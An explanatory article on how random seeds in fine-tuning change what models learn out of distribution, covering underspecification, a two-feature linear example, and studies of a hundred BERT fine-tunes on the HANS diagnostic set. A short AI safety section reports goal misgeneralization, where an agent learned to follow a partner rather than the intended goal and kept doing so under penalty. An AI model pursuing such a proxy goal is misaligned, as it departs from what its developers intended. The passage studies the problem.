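# How random seeds change what fine-tuned models learn outside their training distribution

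## Why training data can leave the learned rule undetermined

Developers usually build a modern AI model in two stages. In pretraining, a neural network learns from a very large body of general data, such as web text or photographs. In fine-tuning, which is much shorter, developers train the network further on examples of a particular task. Both stages involve chance, because the training program shuffles the examples and sets some of its starting numbers at random. A single number, the random seed, determines all of these random choices. Repeating a run with the same seed produces the same model, apart from small hardware effects, but changing the seed produces a different model even when the data and method stay the same.

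Changing the random seed used to fine-tune a pretrained model often makes only a trivial difference. But the resulting models can score alike on ordinary tests and still follow different rules on inputs unlike the training data, in which case an arbitrary number has determined how the model behaves. Pretraining should reduce this arbitrariness, because a network that has already learned a lot of structure from billions of words plausibly favors one rule over another before fine-tuning begins. How much it does so is an empirical question, but it is easier to judge after understanding how training data can leave a rule undetermined.

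### What the seed controls

A network's behaviour depends on its weights, or parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. The pretraining seed determines their random starting values and the order of the data. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) measured the seed's effect by assembling ten pretraining runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy at a given size was mostly steady across seeds, but on two science quizzes, agreement between runs on individual questions settled at about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. So two runs with the same score often got different questions right.

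In fine-tuning, most weights start at their pretrained values, so the seed sets far fewer of them. In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) studied BERT, a Google language model with 340 million parameters. Fine-tuning BERT for classification adds a new output layer, and only that layer's 2,048 weights (0.0006% of the model) start from a random draw. The seed also sets the order of the examples and the dropout masks, which in this study switched off a random 10% of the network at each training step. The researchers fine-tuned BERT on three small datasets with every combination of 25 draws of the output layer and 25 data orders, and found that the two contributed about equally to the variation in validation scores.

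With larger models, developers often train a small adapter instead of the whole network. The common method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. In the standard setup, which *AILoRA* (2025) summarises, a pretrained weight matrix W₀ stays frozen and training adds a correction to it:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

Here A and B are two thin matrices, r is their rank (small compared with the size of W₀) and α is a scaling constant. A starts with random values and B starts at zero, so the correction is zero and fine-tuning begins at the pretrained model. The random draw of A still matters, because while B is zero, the gradient changes only B, and the first change to W is the ordinary gradient step multiplied by AᵀA. The first step can therefore only go in the few directions that A happened to contain.

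In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) write that seeds affect large language models in general through the same two channels, batch order and parameter initialization. They also note that researchers rarely compare several seeds because fine-tuning a large model is expensive.

### Tests that cannot separate two rules

After training, developers usually check a model on held-out examples, which come from the same source as the training data but which the model has not trained on. This is an in-distribution test. An out-of-distribution (OOD) test uses examples from a different source, such as another hospital, another accent, or a kind of sentence that the training set lacked.

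The distinction matters because of proxies. A proxy is a feature or rule that matches the intended one on the training data but not everywhere. An in-distribution test cannot expose a perfect proxy, since the proxy gives the right answer there too. To tell the two apart, researchers build a diagnostic set, a collection of examples on which the intended rule and the proxy give different answers. HANS, for instance, is a diagnostic set for the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. "The judge thanked the lawyer" and "the lawyer thanked the judge" share all their words, yet neither implies the other, so a model that relies on word overlap gets the pair wrong. (One hundred fine-tunes of a single BERT model, near-identical on the ordinary test, scattered widely on HANS.)

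This problem is called underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2022; first released in 2020) defines it as a property of a pipeline, meaning the full procedure for training and validating a model. A pipeline is underspecified when it can return many distinct models with equally strong test performance. *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021), a plain-language account, describes it as a gap between the requirements people have in mind and those the pipeline enforces. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) uses a narrower definition that fits the seed question well, counting the ways to fit the data that lead to different out-of-distribution predictions.

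D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from structural mismatch between training and deployment, which can also make a model fail outside its training data. Suppose doctors draw ink marks around the skin lesions that worry them, and every model trained on their photographs learns to look for ink. All the models then fail on unmarked lesions in the same way, so rerunning with a new seed doesn't reveal the problem. Fixing it requires different data or a different method. An underspecified pipeline, by contrast, may well return a good model on one run and a bad one on the next, and their validation scores won't show which is which.

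"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" (D'Amour et al., 2020) includes an example in which models were trained with different seeds to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The models were then tested on images from a camera type absent from training. Performance on the new camera varied more between seeds than the standard validation results would suggest.

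The pattern persists in newer models. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned six copies of a speech recognizer built on a two-billion-parameter language model, each with a different seed, on 460 hours of speech. On held-out speech from the training source, the copies' word error rates (roughly the share of words a transcript gets wrong) differed by at most 0.04 percentage points. On Common Voice, a separate collection of recordings, they differed by 8.57 points, and the copy with the best in-domain score was the worst of the six. Harder material explains some of the extra spread, but they estimate that the change of source explains most of it.

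Every run started from the same weights, including the adapter's, so the seed could affect training only through data order and dropout. Most of the variation in accuracy gaps between groups of speakers remained when dropout was turned off. Six runs is a small sample, and the effect was weaker in a version of the model four times larger (2.66 points on Common Voice against 0.06 in-domain, over three seeds). The experiment does not identify which rule each copy learned, but it does show that the held-out score did not reveal the differences between copies.

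### Two features and one target

A linear model with two input features, x₁ and x₂, and two weights, a and b, illustrates the mechanism. Its output is ax₁ + bx₂, and in every training example both features equal the target y. The developer may care about x₁, with x₂ only a proxy for it, but nothing in the data distinguishes them.

Gradient descent trains the model by repeatedly moving each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. With squared loss, the error on an example is ½(ay + by − y)². Its derivatives with respect to a and b are both (a + b − 1)y², so each step adds the same amount to both weights. The sum a + b moves until it reaches 1, where the fit is perfect, and the difference a − b never changes.

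A run that starts at (0.3, 0.1) ends at (0.6, 0.4), and a run that starts at (0.1, 0.3) ends at (0.4, 0.6). Both models fit the training data perfectly and will pass any held-out test in which the features agree. On the input (1, −1), where the features disagree, the output is a − b. Training did not change this difference, so one model outputs 0.2 and the other outputs −0.2. If the task is to say yes or no according to the sign, the two models give opposite answers only because they started at different points.

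Each model uses both features but gives slightly more weight to one. That small difference is enough to decide the answer when the features conflict.

The same thing happens in linear regression with any number of features. Gradient descent leaves unchanged the part of the starting weights that lies in directions the training inputs do not span, and it ends at the perfect fit closest to the start. *Overparameterized Nonlinear Learning* (Oymak and Soltanolkotabi, 2018) starts from this result and proves approximate versions for some nonlinear models, under conditions on how the model behaves near its starting point.

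In practice, some training choices reduce the effect of the starting weights. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) trained small image classifiers from scratch while varying the scale of the random starting weights. With plain stochastic gradient descent, which uses a small batch of examples at each step, and a low learning rate, test accuracy varied by 26.5 percentage points across starting scales, even though every setting exceeded 99.5% accuracy on the training data. Training for 5,000 epochs (passes through the data) barely changed that range. But Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight, cut it to 4.3 points, and a well-tuned standard recipe with larger steps and weight decay cut it to zero.

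So the surviving difference depends on the training recipe. This is only partly reassuring. Das and colleagues average over seeds at each scale, so their measure can fall to zero while individual seeds still disagree about which features to use. And weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at every step, would make a − b smaller in the two-feature model without changing its sign. Fine-tuning also tends to be short and use small steps. Dodge and colleagues ran three epochs at a learning rate of 0.00002, while the main experiments on image classifiers ran 300 epochs starting at 0.001. So fine-tuning is probably closer to the regime in which the starting point's influence persists, although the networks are too different for an exact comparison.

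### Starting from a pretrained model

If the starting point can decide the rule, then pretraining matters a great deal, because pretraining supplies the starting point. Shachaf, Brutzkus and Globerson (2021), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Fine-tuning with Linear Teachers*, write out the linear case. Let θ_S be the pretrained weights and θ_T the weights that would solve the new task. Fine-tuning on the new task's examples produces

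γ = P⊥θ_S + P∥θ_T

where P∥ keeps the part of a weight vector that lies in directions the fine-tuning inputs span, and P⊥ keeps the rest. The model learns the new task in the directions that its data cover and keeps its pretrained weights in the others. In the two-feature example the covered direction is the sum and the uncovered direction is the difference.

In their formula, the expected error is the mismatch between θ_T and θ_S in the uncovered directions, weighted by how much the inputs vary there. If in-distribution inputs never vary in such a direction, a mismatch there adds nothing to the measured error, however large it is. Inputs from another distribution can vary in that direction, and the mismatch then adds to the error.

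Suppose pretraining leaves the two-feature model with a difference d = a − b between its weights, and fine-tuning adds random noise to d with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1. This noise is an extra assumption, because in the strict example every gradient changes both weights equally, whatever the order of the examples. In practice, noise could arise because dropout can hide one feature but not the other, a randomly initialized adapter can change one weight more than the other, and real features rarely match exactly.

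If the noise follows a normal distribution, the chance that it reverses the sign of d depends only on the ratio of d to 0.1:

| Pretrained difference d | Share of fine-tuning runs in which the sign flips |
| --- | --- |
| 0.5 | about 3 in 10 million |
| 0.2 | 2.3% |
| 0.1 | 16% |
| 0.05 | 31% |

At d = 0.5, pretraining effectively determines which feature the model uses, so every fine-tuned copy will follow the first feature when the two conflict. At d = 0.05, pretraining leaves this open, and nearly a third of the copies will follow the second feature instead. In both cases, all the copies fit the fine-tuning data equally well.

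Low variation between seeds is not evidence that the model has learned the right rule, since it may only mean that pretraining strongly favored one rule. If the second feature is the intended one, then d = 0.5 means that every copy relies on the proxy. The pipeline is then no longer underspecified, but it fails uniformly, as in the ink-mark case. The value of d also depends on a pretraining run that had its own seed, so a choice that looks fixed across fine-tuning runs could still be an arbitrary result of the pretraining seed.

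### Why this matters for AI safety

A faulty objective can lead a model to pursue something its developers didn't intend. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows that this can also happen when the feedback during training is correct, because an unintended goal can earn good scores too. In one example, an agent is rewarded for visiting coloured spheres in the right order. During training it shares the environment with an expert that always does so, which means that following the expert works as well as knowing the order. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent kept following it despite repeated penalties, while avoiding obstacles as skilfully as before.

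Their formal account generalizes the two-feature example. Two parameter settings both do well in training but behave differently at test time. Which one training produces depends on the model's inductive biases (its built-in preference for some solutions over others) and on random effects such as initialization. The sphere-visiting agent shows that training can produce an agent that follows a proxy. A safety claim about the training method depends on how often this would happen if the training were repeated with new seeds, which has to be measured separately.

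Thoroughly testing a single trained model provides good evidence about that model but weak evidence about the procedure that produced it, and developers retrain often. A safety result for last month's model applies to this month's only if the procedure reliably produces the same rule, and a handful of reruns may not be enough to establish that. In the two-feature model with d = 0.2, thirty fine-tuning runs have about an even chance of all agreeing, even though roughly one run in 44 would follow the other feature.

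## One hundred fine-tunes of one BERT model

Most early analyses of BERT relied on a single fine-tuning run. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT one hundred times. Every run started from the pretrained weights of bert-base-uncased (the smaller of the two original BERT models, in the version that ignores capital letters) and lasted three epochs on the same training set. The runs differed only in the random starting weights of the output layer and the order of the training examples.

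Interpreting the wide spread of their scores on HANS takes some knowledge of the training data and of how that test works.

### Sentence inference and its training data

The task is natural language inference. The model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and labels the pair as entailment (the hypothesis must be true if the premise is), contradiction or neutral. For example, "You outwitted me" contradicts "You have never outwitted me".

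The training data came from MNLI, which Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) introduced in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*. For each line of text, a crowdworker wrote three sentences about it, one definitely correct, one possibly correct and one definitely incorrect. The lines came from ten genres, including phone conversations, travel guides and fiction. The training set has 392,702 sentence pairs from five of these genres. The held-out set that McCoy, Min and Linzen used has 9,815 pairs from the same five, so it is an in-distribution test.

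People who write sentences this way seldom produce a false one by rearranging the words of a true one, so a premise that contains every word of a hypothesis usually entails it. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) counted 2,158 training pairs that fit this pattern and 261 that break it. Of those 261, 133 have a negation only in the premise (as in "I don't care" and "I care"), and a model could handle them with a second shortcut about negation. That leaves 128 pairs, about one in 3,000 training pairs, as clear evidence against relying on word overlap.

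Unlike in the two-feature example, then, the data do favor the intended rule, but very faintly.

### Three shortcuts and a test for them

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen built HANS to detect three shortcuts, which they call heuristics:

- **Lexical overlap:** assume that a premise entails any hypothesis made from its words. This leads from "The doctor was paid by the actor" to the wrong conclusion "The doctor paid the actor".
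- **Subsequence:** assume that a premise entails any unbroken string of its words. "The doctor near the actor danced" then yields "The actor danced".
- **Constituent:** assume that a premise entails any complete phrase or clause inside it. "If the artist slept, the actor ran" then yields "The artist slept".

HANS has ten sentence templates for each heuristic, five on which the heuristic gives the right answer and five on which it gives the wrong one. Each template generates 1,000 sentence pairs, for a total of 30,000. The heuristics are nested (every constituent is also a subsequence), so the pairs for a broader heuristic exclude any that fall under a narrower one. The vocabulary was chosen to make every sentence plausible, so a model can't succeed just by noticing that a sentence like "the book read the student" is implausible. HANS has only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, and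 an answer of either "contradiction" or "neutral" counts as non-entailment.

A model that always follows the heuristics scores 100% on examples where they give the right label and 0% on the rest. Random guessing scores 50%. Three people with linguistics training averaged 97%. Online workers scored only 76%, but they did about equally well on both labels, so their mistakes probably didn't come from these heuristics.

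### What the hundred models did

All hundred models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the held-out MNLI examples. Any two of them agreed on 93.1% of the examples on average, whereas two models with this accuracy and unrelated errors would agree on about 73% at most. All hundred got the same 6,526 of the 9,815 examples right and the same 526 wrong. Some of those 526 have doubtful labels, while others require counting or knowledge of the world. Any two models still disagreed on about 680 examples on average, so even in distribution they differed somewhat despite their similar scores.

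MNLI's large size probably helps keep the scores steady. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) compared five seeds on two standard collections of language tasks and found large variation on several tasks. On COPA, a small test of causal reasoning, the scores had a standard deviation of about 3.6 points (a variance of 12.83). No seed did consistently better than the rest, including 42, which has a reputation for being lucky.

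HANS has six categories, two for each heuristic. In the three where the heuristic gives the right answer, every model scored at least 93%, which is not very informative. In the three where it gives the wrong answer, average accuracy was 28% for lexical overlap, 13% for constituents and 5% for subsequences. Accuracy varied widely only for lexical overlap, from 5% to 55%, with a standard deviation of 12 points. It ranged from 3% to 24% for constituents and from 1% to 14% for subsequences.

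Five of the six categories were fairly stable, but two of those five were stable because nearly every model failed. The averages also hide large differences between constructions. The table gives figures from *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* for nine of the fifteen constructions on which the heuristics fail. In every example, the second sentence doesn't follow from the first.

| Heuristic | Example | Lowest | Mean | Highest | Standard deviation |
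| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lexical overlap | The senators mentioned the artist → The artist mentioned the senators | 0% | 19% | 66% | 17 |
| Lexical overlap | The judge behind the manager saw the doctors → The doctors saw the manager | 4% | 41% | 76% | 18 |
| Lexical overlap | The actors called the banker who the tourists saw → The banker called the tourists | 9% | 33% | 67% | 14 |
| Lexical overlap | The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists → The presidents saw the tourists | 12% | 45% | 72% | 15 |
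| Lexical overlap | The senators were helped by the managers → The senators helped the managers | 0% | 1% | 4% | 1 |
| Subsequence | The managers near the scientist shouted → The scientist shouted | 0% | 12% | 35% | 7 |
| Constituent | Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor → The senators ran | 14% | 41% | 70% | 12 |
| Constituent | The tourists said that the lawyer saw the banker → The lawyer saw the banker | 2% | 17% | 42% | 8 |
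| Constituent | The judges resigned, or the athletes saw the author → The athletes saw the author | 0% | 0% | 3% | 1 |

Accuracy on the "unless" construction varied about as much as on the lexical-overlap ones, but the average for the constituent category looks stable because three of its five constructions stayed near zero. Passives belong to the most variable category, but the seed made almost no difference to them. No model got more than 4% of them right, so the pipeline reliably produced the wrong rule for that construction.

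The first row also shows the risk of relying on one run. When McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen introduced HANS, they tested a single fine-tuned BERT, and it scored 0% on swapped subjects and objects. The same procedure could have given 66% with a different seed, but a reader who saw only that run could easily have taken the 0% as a fact about BERT.

### How much the seed changed

The differences are much too large to be test noise. Suppose every run had the same probability p of getting any given example right, with independent answers. Accuracy on 1,000 examples would then vary between runs with a standard deviation of

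√(p(1 − p)/1000)

which is largest at p = 0.5, where it equals 1.6 percentage points. On swapped subjects and objects the actual figure was 17 points. A run that does well on this construction must therefore do well on many of its examples together, across different nouns and verbs, and that is what a difference in the learned rule would look like.

Most runs relied on the word-overlap heuristic, and the seed changed how much they relied on it more often than whether they did. The models averaged 28% on the lexical-overlap category, which means they gave the heuristic's answer 72% of the time. If the hundred scores followed a bell curve with this mean and spread, only about three would be above the 50% that guessing achieves. The runs also did not divide into some that learned grammar and others that learned word overlap. If they had, accuracies would cluster near 0% and 100%, but no run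 exceeded 76% on any of these constructions.

Some of the higher scores may not reflect knowledge of grammar. On the "presidents and tourists" construction, the models correctly rejected the hypothesis 45% of the time. On matching pairs where the hypothesis does follow ("The secretaries saw the scientists and the actors", so "The secretaries saw the actors"), they averaged 83%, well below their scores on the other entailed constructions. Part of their success with conjunctions could therefore come from answering "entailment" less often whenever a sentence contains "and". Prepositional phrases give better evidence of grammatical knowledge, because the models rejected 41% of the false hypotheses while accepting nearly all the true ones.

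### The same instability on other tests

Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, used fewer seeds but tested many more models and datasets than just BERT-base and HANS. They trained eight models ten times each, including BERT, two of its successors (RoBERTa and XLNet) and an older kind of network without transformer layers. The training data combined MNLI with an earlier inference dataset of image captions. They tested every model on three standard sets and twelve diagnostic sets, which covered difficulties such as spelling errors, negation and numbers.

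Changing the seed hardly affected standard scores but changed some diagnostic scores a great deal. RoBERTa-large scored 90.0% on MNLI with a standard deviation of 0.17 points, but 61.3% on a test of numerical reasoning with a standard deviation of 5.25. Adjusted for the sizes of the two test sets, the second standard deviation is 27 times the first. Diender (2023), in *Random Seed Influence on Language Model Generalizability*, later compared thirty RoBERTa runs with the hundred BERT runs and found that RoBERTa did better on HANS but appeared more sensitive to the seed.

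Zhou and colleagues report a standard deviation of only 1.5 points for BERT-base on the whole of HANS. This is lower than the hundred runs might suggest, mostly because averaging across categories hides most of the effect. The volatile lexical-overlap category makes up one sixth of HANS, so a standard deviation of 12 points there adds only about 2 points to the standard deviation of the overall score.

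Zhou and colleagues also worked out where the variance comes from. Let Cᵢ equal 1 if a run gets example i right and 0 if it gets it wrong. For a test with N examples, the variance of accuracy across seeds is

Var(accuracy) = (1/N²) Σᵢ Var(Cᵢ) + (2/N²) Σᵢ<ⱼ Cov(Cᵢ, Cⱼ)

The first term measures how unstable the individual answers are, and the second measures how much they change together. For BERT-base on MNLI, the first term alone would give a standard deviation of 0.18 points, not far from the actual 0.24. On HANS it would give 0.10 points, against an actual 1.51, so nearly all the variation comes from examples that change together. The same holds for swapped subjects and objects in the hundred runs, where the first term alone would give a standard deviation of at most the 1.6 points calculated earlier and so accounts for less than 1% of the variance.

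Zhou and colleagues attribute much of the instability to how researchers build diagnostic sets. A template produces a thousand similar sentences, so a small change in the model can flip hundreds of answers at once. Scores varied less on sets drawn from real text. On questions about quantities, BERT-base's scores had a standard deviation of 0.6 points with natural examples and 3.3 with synthetic ones. This is a good reason not to use the HANS spread to predict how much fine-tuned copies would differ on ordinary text from a new source. It is a weaker objection to the claim that the copies learned different rules, since a different rule would also flip many similar answers together.

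Diagnostic scores also fluctuate within a run, which complicates that claim. Zhou and colleagues saved each model every 500 training steps. MNLI accuracy followed a smooth curve, while accuracy on HANS and on numerical reasoning kept rising and falling, sometimes by a lot between neighbouring checkpoints. A final score therefore depends partly on when training stopped, which may account for some of the spread among the hundred models.

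The stopping point doesn't seem to explain all the variation between runs, though. Zhou and colleagues tried choosing each run's best checkpoint by its score on 80% of a diagnostic set, then testing it on the remaining 20%. On HANS this raised mean accuracy from 61.6% to 64.3% but barely changed the standard deviation, which went from 1.57 to 1.51 points. On numerical reasoning the standard deviation fell from 3.49 to 2.64, and on a word-overlap test it tripled. Choosing checkpoints by MNLI accuracy is even less promising, because during training the standard scores had correlations above 0.95 with one another but little relation to several of the diagnostic scores.

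### Why the runs might differ

McCoy, Min and Linzen suggest that the training loss has many local minima, meaning settings of the weights that no small change can improve, and that many of these fit MNLI equally well. Weak inductive biases do little to favor one minimum over another, so the starting weights and the order of the examples determine which one the network reaches. This is a conjecture, because the experiment measured the models' behavior and not the shape of the loss. The two-feature example also shows that equally good solutions can form one connected line instead of separate minima. Researchers who later compared the weights of these same models found clusters, which gives the idea some support.

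Older experiments on small networks trained from scratch support the point about inductive bias. In *Revisiting the poverty of the stimulus*, McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2018) trained networks to turn statements into questions. From examples like "My walrus can giggle", a network could learn to move either the main verb's auxiliary or the first auxiliary to the front. For "My walrus that will eat can giggle", the first rule gives a question beginning with "can" and the second gives one beginning with "will". The training data contained no questions of this kind.

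They trained 100 networks for each combination of six architectures and two versions of the language, 1,200 in all. Some architectures were consistent across seeds. Gated recurrent units without attention chose the first auxiliary almost every time, while those with attention strongly preferred the main one. So an architecture's bias can be strong enough to determine which rule a network learns, though not necessarily the right one. For other architectures, the result depended on the seed. Most networks of one type scored poorly on the withheld questions, but one was nearly perfect. In a follow-up, *Does syntax need to grow on trees?* (2020), accuracy for a single architecture ranged from 17% to 90% across seeds. When the language included agreement between subjects and verbs, an extra clue to sentence structure, all six architectures chose the main auxiliary more often.

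The seed can also determine which of several generalizations a network gets right. Weber, Shekhar and Balasubramanian (2018), in *The Fine Line between Linguistic Generalization and Failure in Seq2Seq-Attention Models*, trained fifty copies of a network to replace each symbol in a string with symbols from a matching set. All fifty scored above 99.7% on ordinary strings, but on strings longer than any in training, their scores ranged from 0.15% to 97.6%. Copies that did better on longer strings tended to do worse on strings with repeated symbols (correlation −0.71). Liška, Kruszewski and Baroni (2018), in *Memorize or generalize?*, tried many initializations of one recurrent network and found that only a small proportion learned to combine known operations in new ways, and then only partly.

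None of these networks had any pretraining, and the researchers had designed the data to leave the rule open. Fine-tuning BERT on MNLI also left the rule open, even though BERT had been pretrained on a large amount of text and nobody had designed MNLI to be ambiguous. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen point out that BERT does well on subject-verb agreement, which requires telling subjects from objects, so pretraining had probably supplied the knowledge needed for the swapped sentences. But the fine-tuning data did not establish that this knowledge mattered for inference.

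All hundred runs also started from the same pretrained model. McCoy, Min and Linzen expected still more variation if pretraining were repeated too. *The MultiBERTs* later made this easier to test by providing 25 separately pretrained copies of BERT-base.

They propose two remedies, stronger inductive biases and training data that cover more kinds of sentence. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen found direct evidence that better data can change the rule BERT learns. When they added 30,000 HANS-like examples to MNLI, about 8% of its size, BERT did very well on HANS with no loss on MNLI. But it didn't always generalize to constructions they had left out of the added data. After training on passives that did not entail the hypothesis, BERT got 0% on passives that did, presumably because it had learned to reject passives in general.

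Raising the average is also easier than making the runs agree. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a method that searches for shortcuts in a dataset and trains a model to rely on them less. With ordinary fine-tuning, BERT-base scored 84.6 ± 0.2% on MNLI and 9.5 ± 9.8% on the lexical-overlap cases that contradict the heuristic, much the same pattern as in 2019. The new method raised its score on those cases to 54.3%, but with a spread of ±18.9 points over three seeds.

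## How fine-tuning runs from one starting point separate

The hundred BERT models were nearly identical when fine-tuning began, yet they ended with very different scores on the lexical-overlap cases. Training must therefore amplify small differences between runs, and the runs must then stay apart. Researchers have studied the first effect mostly in image models and the second in these same BERT models.

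### How training amplifies a tiny difference

A tiny difference at the start can be enough to separate two training runs. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, trained a small image classifier twice with every random choice fixed, but in the second run they changed one weight by the smallest amount 32-bit precision allows, on the order of a ten-billionth. After three passes through the data, one model had 41% accuracy and the other 31%. Both ended near 90%, but over many runs this one-bit change produced nearly as much variation between models as changing all the random choices together.

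This may explain why Dodge and colleagues found that the output layer's starting weights and the data order contributed about equally to BERT's variation. If training amplifies any difference, its source doesn't matter much. Still, some of the effect of the starting weights carried across tasks. One draw gave the best average score on two of their four tasks, the second best on another and the third best on the last.

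By contrast, Summers and Dinneen found that changing one bit in a single-layer linear model leaves its whole training path almost unchanged. The two-feature model is also linear, so it preserves a starting difference without enlarging it.

In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) studied when training amplifies small differences. They trained pairs of identical networks with identical randomness and nudged one of each pair at a chosen moment. They then measured the loss barrier, which is how far the loss rises on the straight line between the two finished networks. In an image model trained from scratch, nudging a single weight at the start produced a large barrier, while the same nudges 0.5% of the way through training had much less effect.

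Summers and Dinneen kept two runs identical for the first 50 of 500 epochs, then let the randomness differ. The final accuracies varied almost as much as when the randomness differed from the start. This seems to conflict with the result from Kwok and colleagues, but they measured barriers after one small perturbation, while Summers and Dinneen measured variation in accuracy under continuing noise. Two networks with no barrier between them can still disagree on individual examples. The first moments of training may therefore determine which region a network ends up in, while later noise still changes its answers within that region.

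Fine-tuning begins after this chaotic phase, so it should be more stable, and it is for small image models. Kwok and colleagues pretrained a network on one set of photographs and fine-tuned it on another. Nudges of up to 1% of the scale of the initial weights left barriers close to zero. BERT was more sensitive to the size of the nudge.

### Runs that never learn the task

Some of BERT's sensitivity to seeds comes simply from runs that fail to train. When researchers fine-tune the larger BERT model on a small dataset, some runs end up no better than always giving the most common label. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020), in *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*, traced these failures to vanishing gradients. The training signal nearly disappears in the lower layers, so only the top of the network changes, and the training loss stays near ln 2, the loss from giving two labels equal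 probability.

The usual BERT recipe caused part of the problem by leaving out bias correction, which keeps the Adam optimizer's first steps small. Mosbach and colleagues restored it and trained for 20 epochs instead of three. Across 25 seeds, the standard deviation fell from 4.5 to 2.7 points on a small inference dataset, from 3.9 to 0.8 on a paraphrase dataset and from 25.6 to 1.8 on CoLA, a test of grammatical judgment. Almost all the failures went away when they cut three datasets to 1,000 examples but kept the original number of training steps, although many researchers had blamed small datasets for the failures.

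A developer can easily spot a failed run by its poor score on the ordinary validation set and discard it. The hundred models did not fail this way, since they all scored about 84% on MNLI. Mosbach and colleagues also saw no such instability in BERT-base, the version used for those models. But even among successful runs of the larger BERT, models with the same training loss differed noticeably in validation accuracy, so correcting the optimizer did not remove all the variation.

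### Measuring the line between two models

McCoy, Min and Linzen had guessed that their models ended in different local minima. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, tested something close to this on the same hundred models. They took the weights of two models, θ_A and θ_B, and blended them:

θ_α = αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B

They evaluated the blend at eleven values of α from 0 to 1, measuring its loss L on 512 MNLI validation examples. The barrier height is the most that the loss rises above a straight line drawn between the losses of the two endpoints:

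BH(θ_A, θ_B) = max over α of [L(θ_α) − αL(θ_A) − (1 − α)L(θ_B)]

This can miss a hump in the middle of a path. Suppose the loss at five evenly spaced points is 0.50, 0.20, 0.45, 0.20 and 0.50. It never rises above 0.50, so the barrier height is zero, even though a hump of 0.25 separates two low points. Juneja and colleagues therefore defined the convexity gap, which is the largest barrier height on any stretch of the line:

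CG(θ_A, θ_B) = max over γ and β of BH(γθ_A + (1 − γ)θ_B, βθ_A + (1 − β)θ_B)

In the example the convexity gap is 0.25. A group of models with small convexity gaps between them shares a basin, roughly speaking. (Strictly, a basin also requires low loss on blends of three or more models.)

### Two clusters among the hundred models

Juneja and colleagues first compared the five models that did best on the contrary lexical-overlap cases with the five that did worst. Along a straight line between the weights of two models in the same group, MNLI loss did not rise substantially, but it rose clearly between models from different groups. This is surprising because they measured the loss on ordinary MNLI examples, on which the two groups score nearly the same.

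They then computed the convexity gap for every pair of the hundred models and ran a standard clustering method on the results, which divided the models into clusters of 88 and 12. They repeated the procedure with 100 models fine-tuned on QQP, a set of question pairs from the website Quora in which the task is to spot duplicates, and 48 fine-tuned on CoLA. The diagnostic set for QQP, called PAWS-QQP, contains questions with their words rearranged, which often changes the meaning. For CoLA, the out-of-distribution sentences come from linguistics papers not used for the training set.

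| Test | Larger cluster, mean (standard deviation) | Smaller cluster, mean (standard deviation) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MNLI, accuracy | 0.844 (0.002) | 0.839 (0.002) |
| HANS, contrary lexical-overlap cases, accuracy | 0.301 (0.110) | 0.096 (0.033) |
| QQP, F1 score | 0.879 (0.001) | 0.872 (0.002) |
| PAWS-QQP, F1 score | 0.436 (0.005) | 0.424 (0.004) |
| CoLA in distribution, correlation with correct labels | 0.601 (0.017) | 0.600 (one model) |
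| CoLA out of distribution, correlation with correct labels | 0.537 (0.015) | 0.576 (one model) |

The most striking result is on MNLI, where the two clusters differ by half a point on the ordinary test but by 20 points on the lexical-overlap cases. Lexical-overlap scores also vary widely within the larger cluster, with a standard deviation of 11 points. Based on the table and the cluster sizes, the division into two clusters accounts for about 29% of the variance in these scores. Most of the rest is variation among the 88 models in the larger cluster. A model's position relative to the two cluster centres predicts its score better than cluster membership alone, so the boundary between the clusters is somewhat gradual.

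Neither cluster learned the intended rule. The 12 models behave as if a sentence were an unordered bag of words. The 88 rely more on sentence structure, but this makes them prone to the constituent heuristic. The 12 tend to do better on cases that contradict that heuristic, probably because they ignore the structure it depends on.

Longer training didn't bring the clusters together. Juneja and colleagues followed the QQP models through fine-tuning and found that some models near the boundary drifted towards the better-generalizing cluster, while models deep inside either cluster moved closer to its centre. So it may be possible to predict early in a run which rule the final model will follow.

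The two kinds of MNLI model are less isolated than the word "basin" suggests. Juneja and colleagues found curved paths between them along which the MNLI loss stays nearly constant, though performance on the lexical-overlap cases gets worse partway along. Loss barriers therefore separate the clusters only along straight lines, and the low-loss region around them contains many models that rely on word overlap. The models also group strongly by the plain distance between their weights, so the barriers might be a side effect of runs having moved in different directions.

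### Whether the clusters only track quality

The smaller cluster may simply contain worse models. Juneja and colleagues discuss this possibility in an appendix, and their numbers give it some support. Scores on MNLI vary so little that half a point equals 2.5 standard deviations of the larger cluster, while the 20-point gap on lexical overlap equals only 1.9. They reply that the clusters overlap less on HANS, but the difference is small. The best of the smaller cluster's 12 models is 1.3 standard deviations below the larger cluster's mean on HANS, compared with 1.0 on MNLI.

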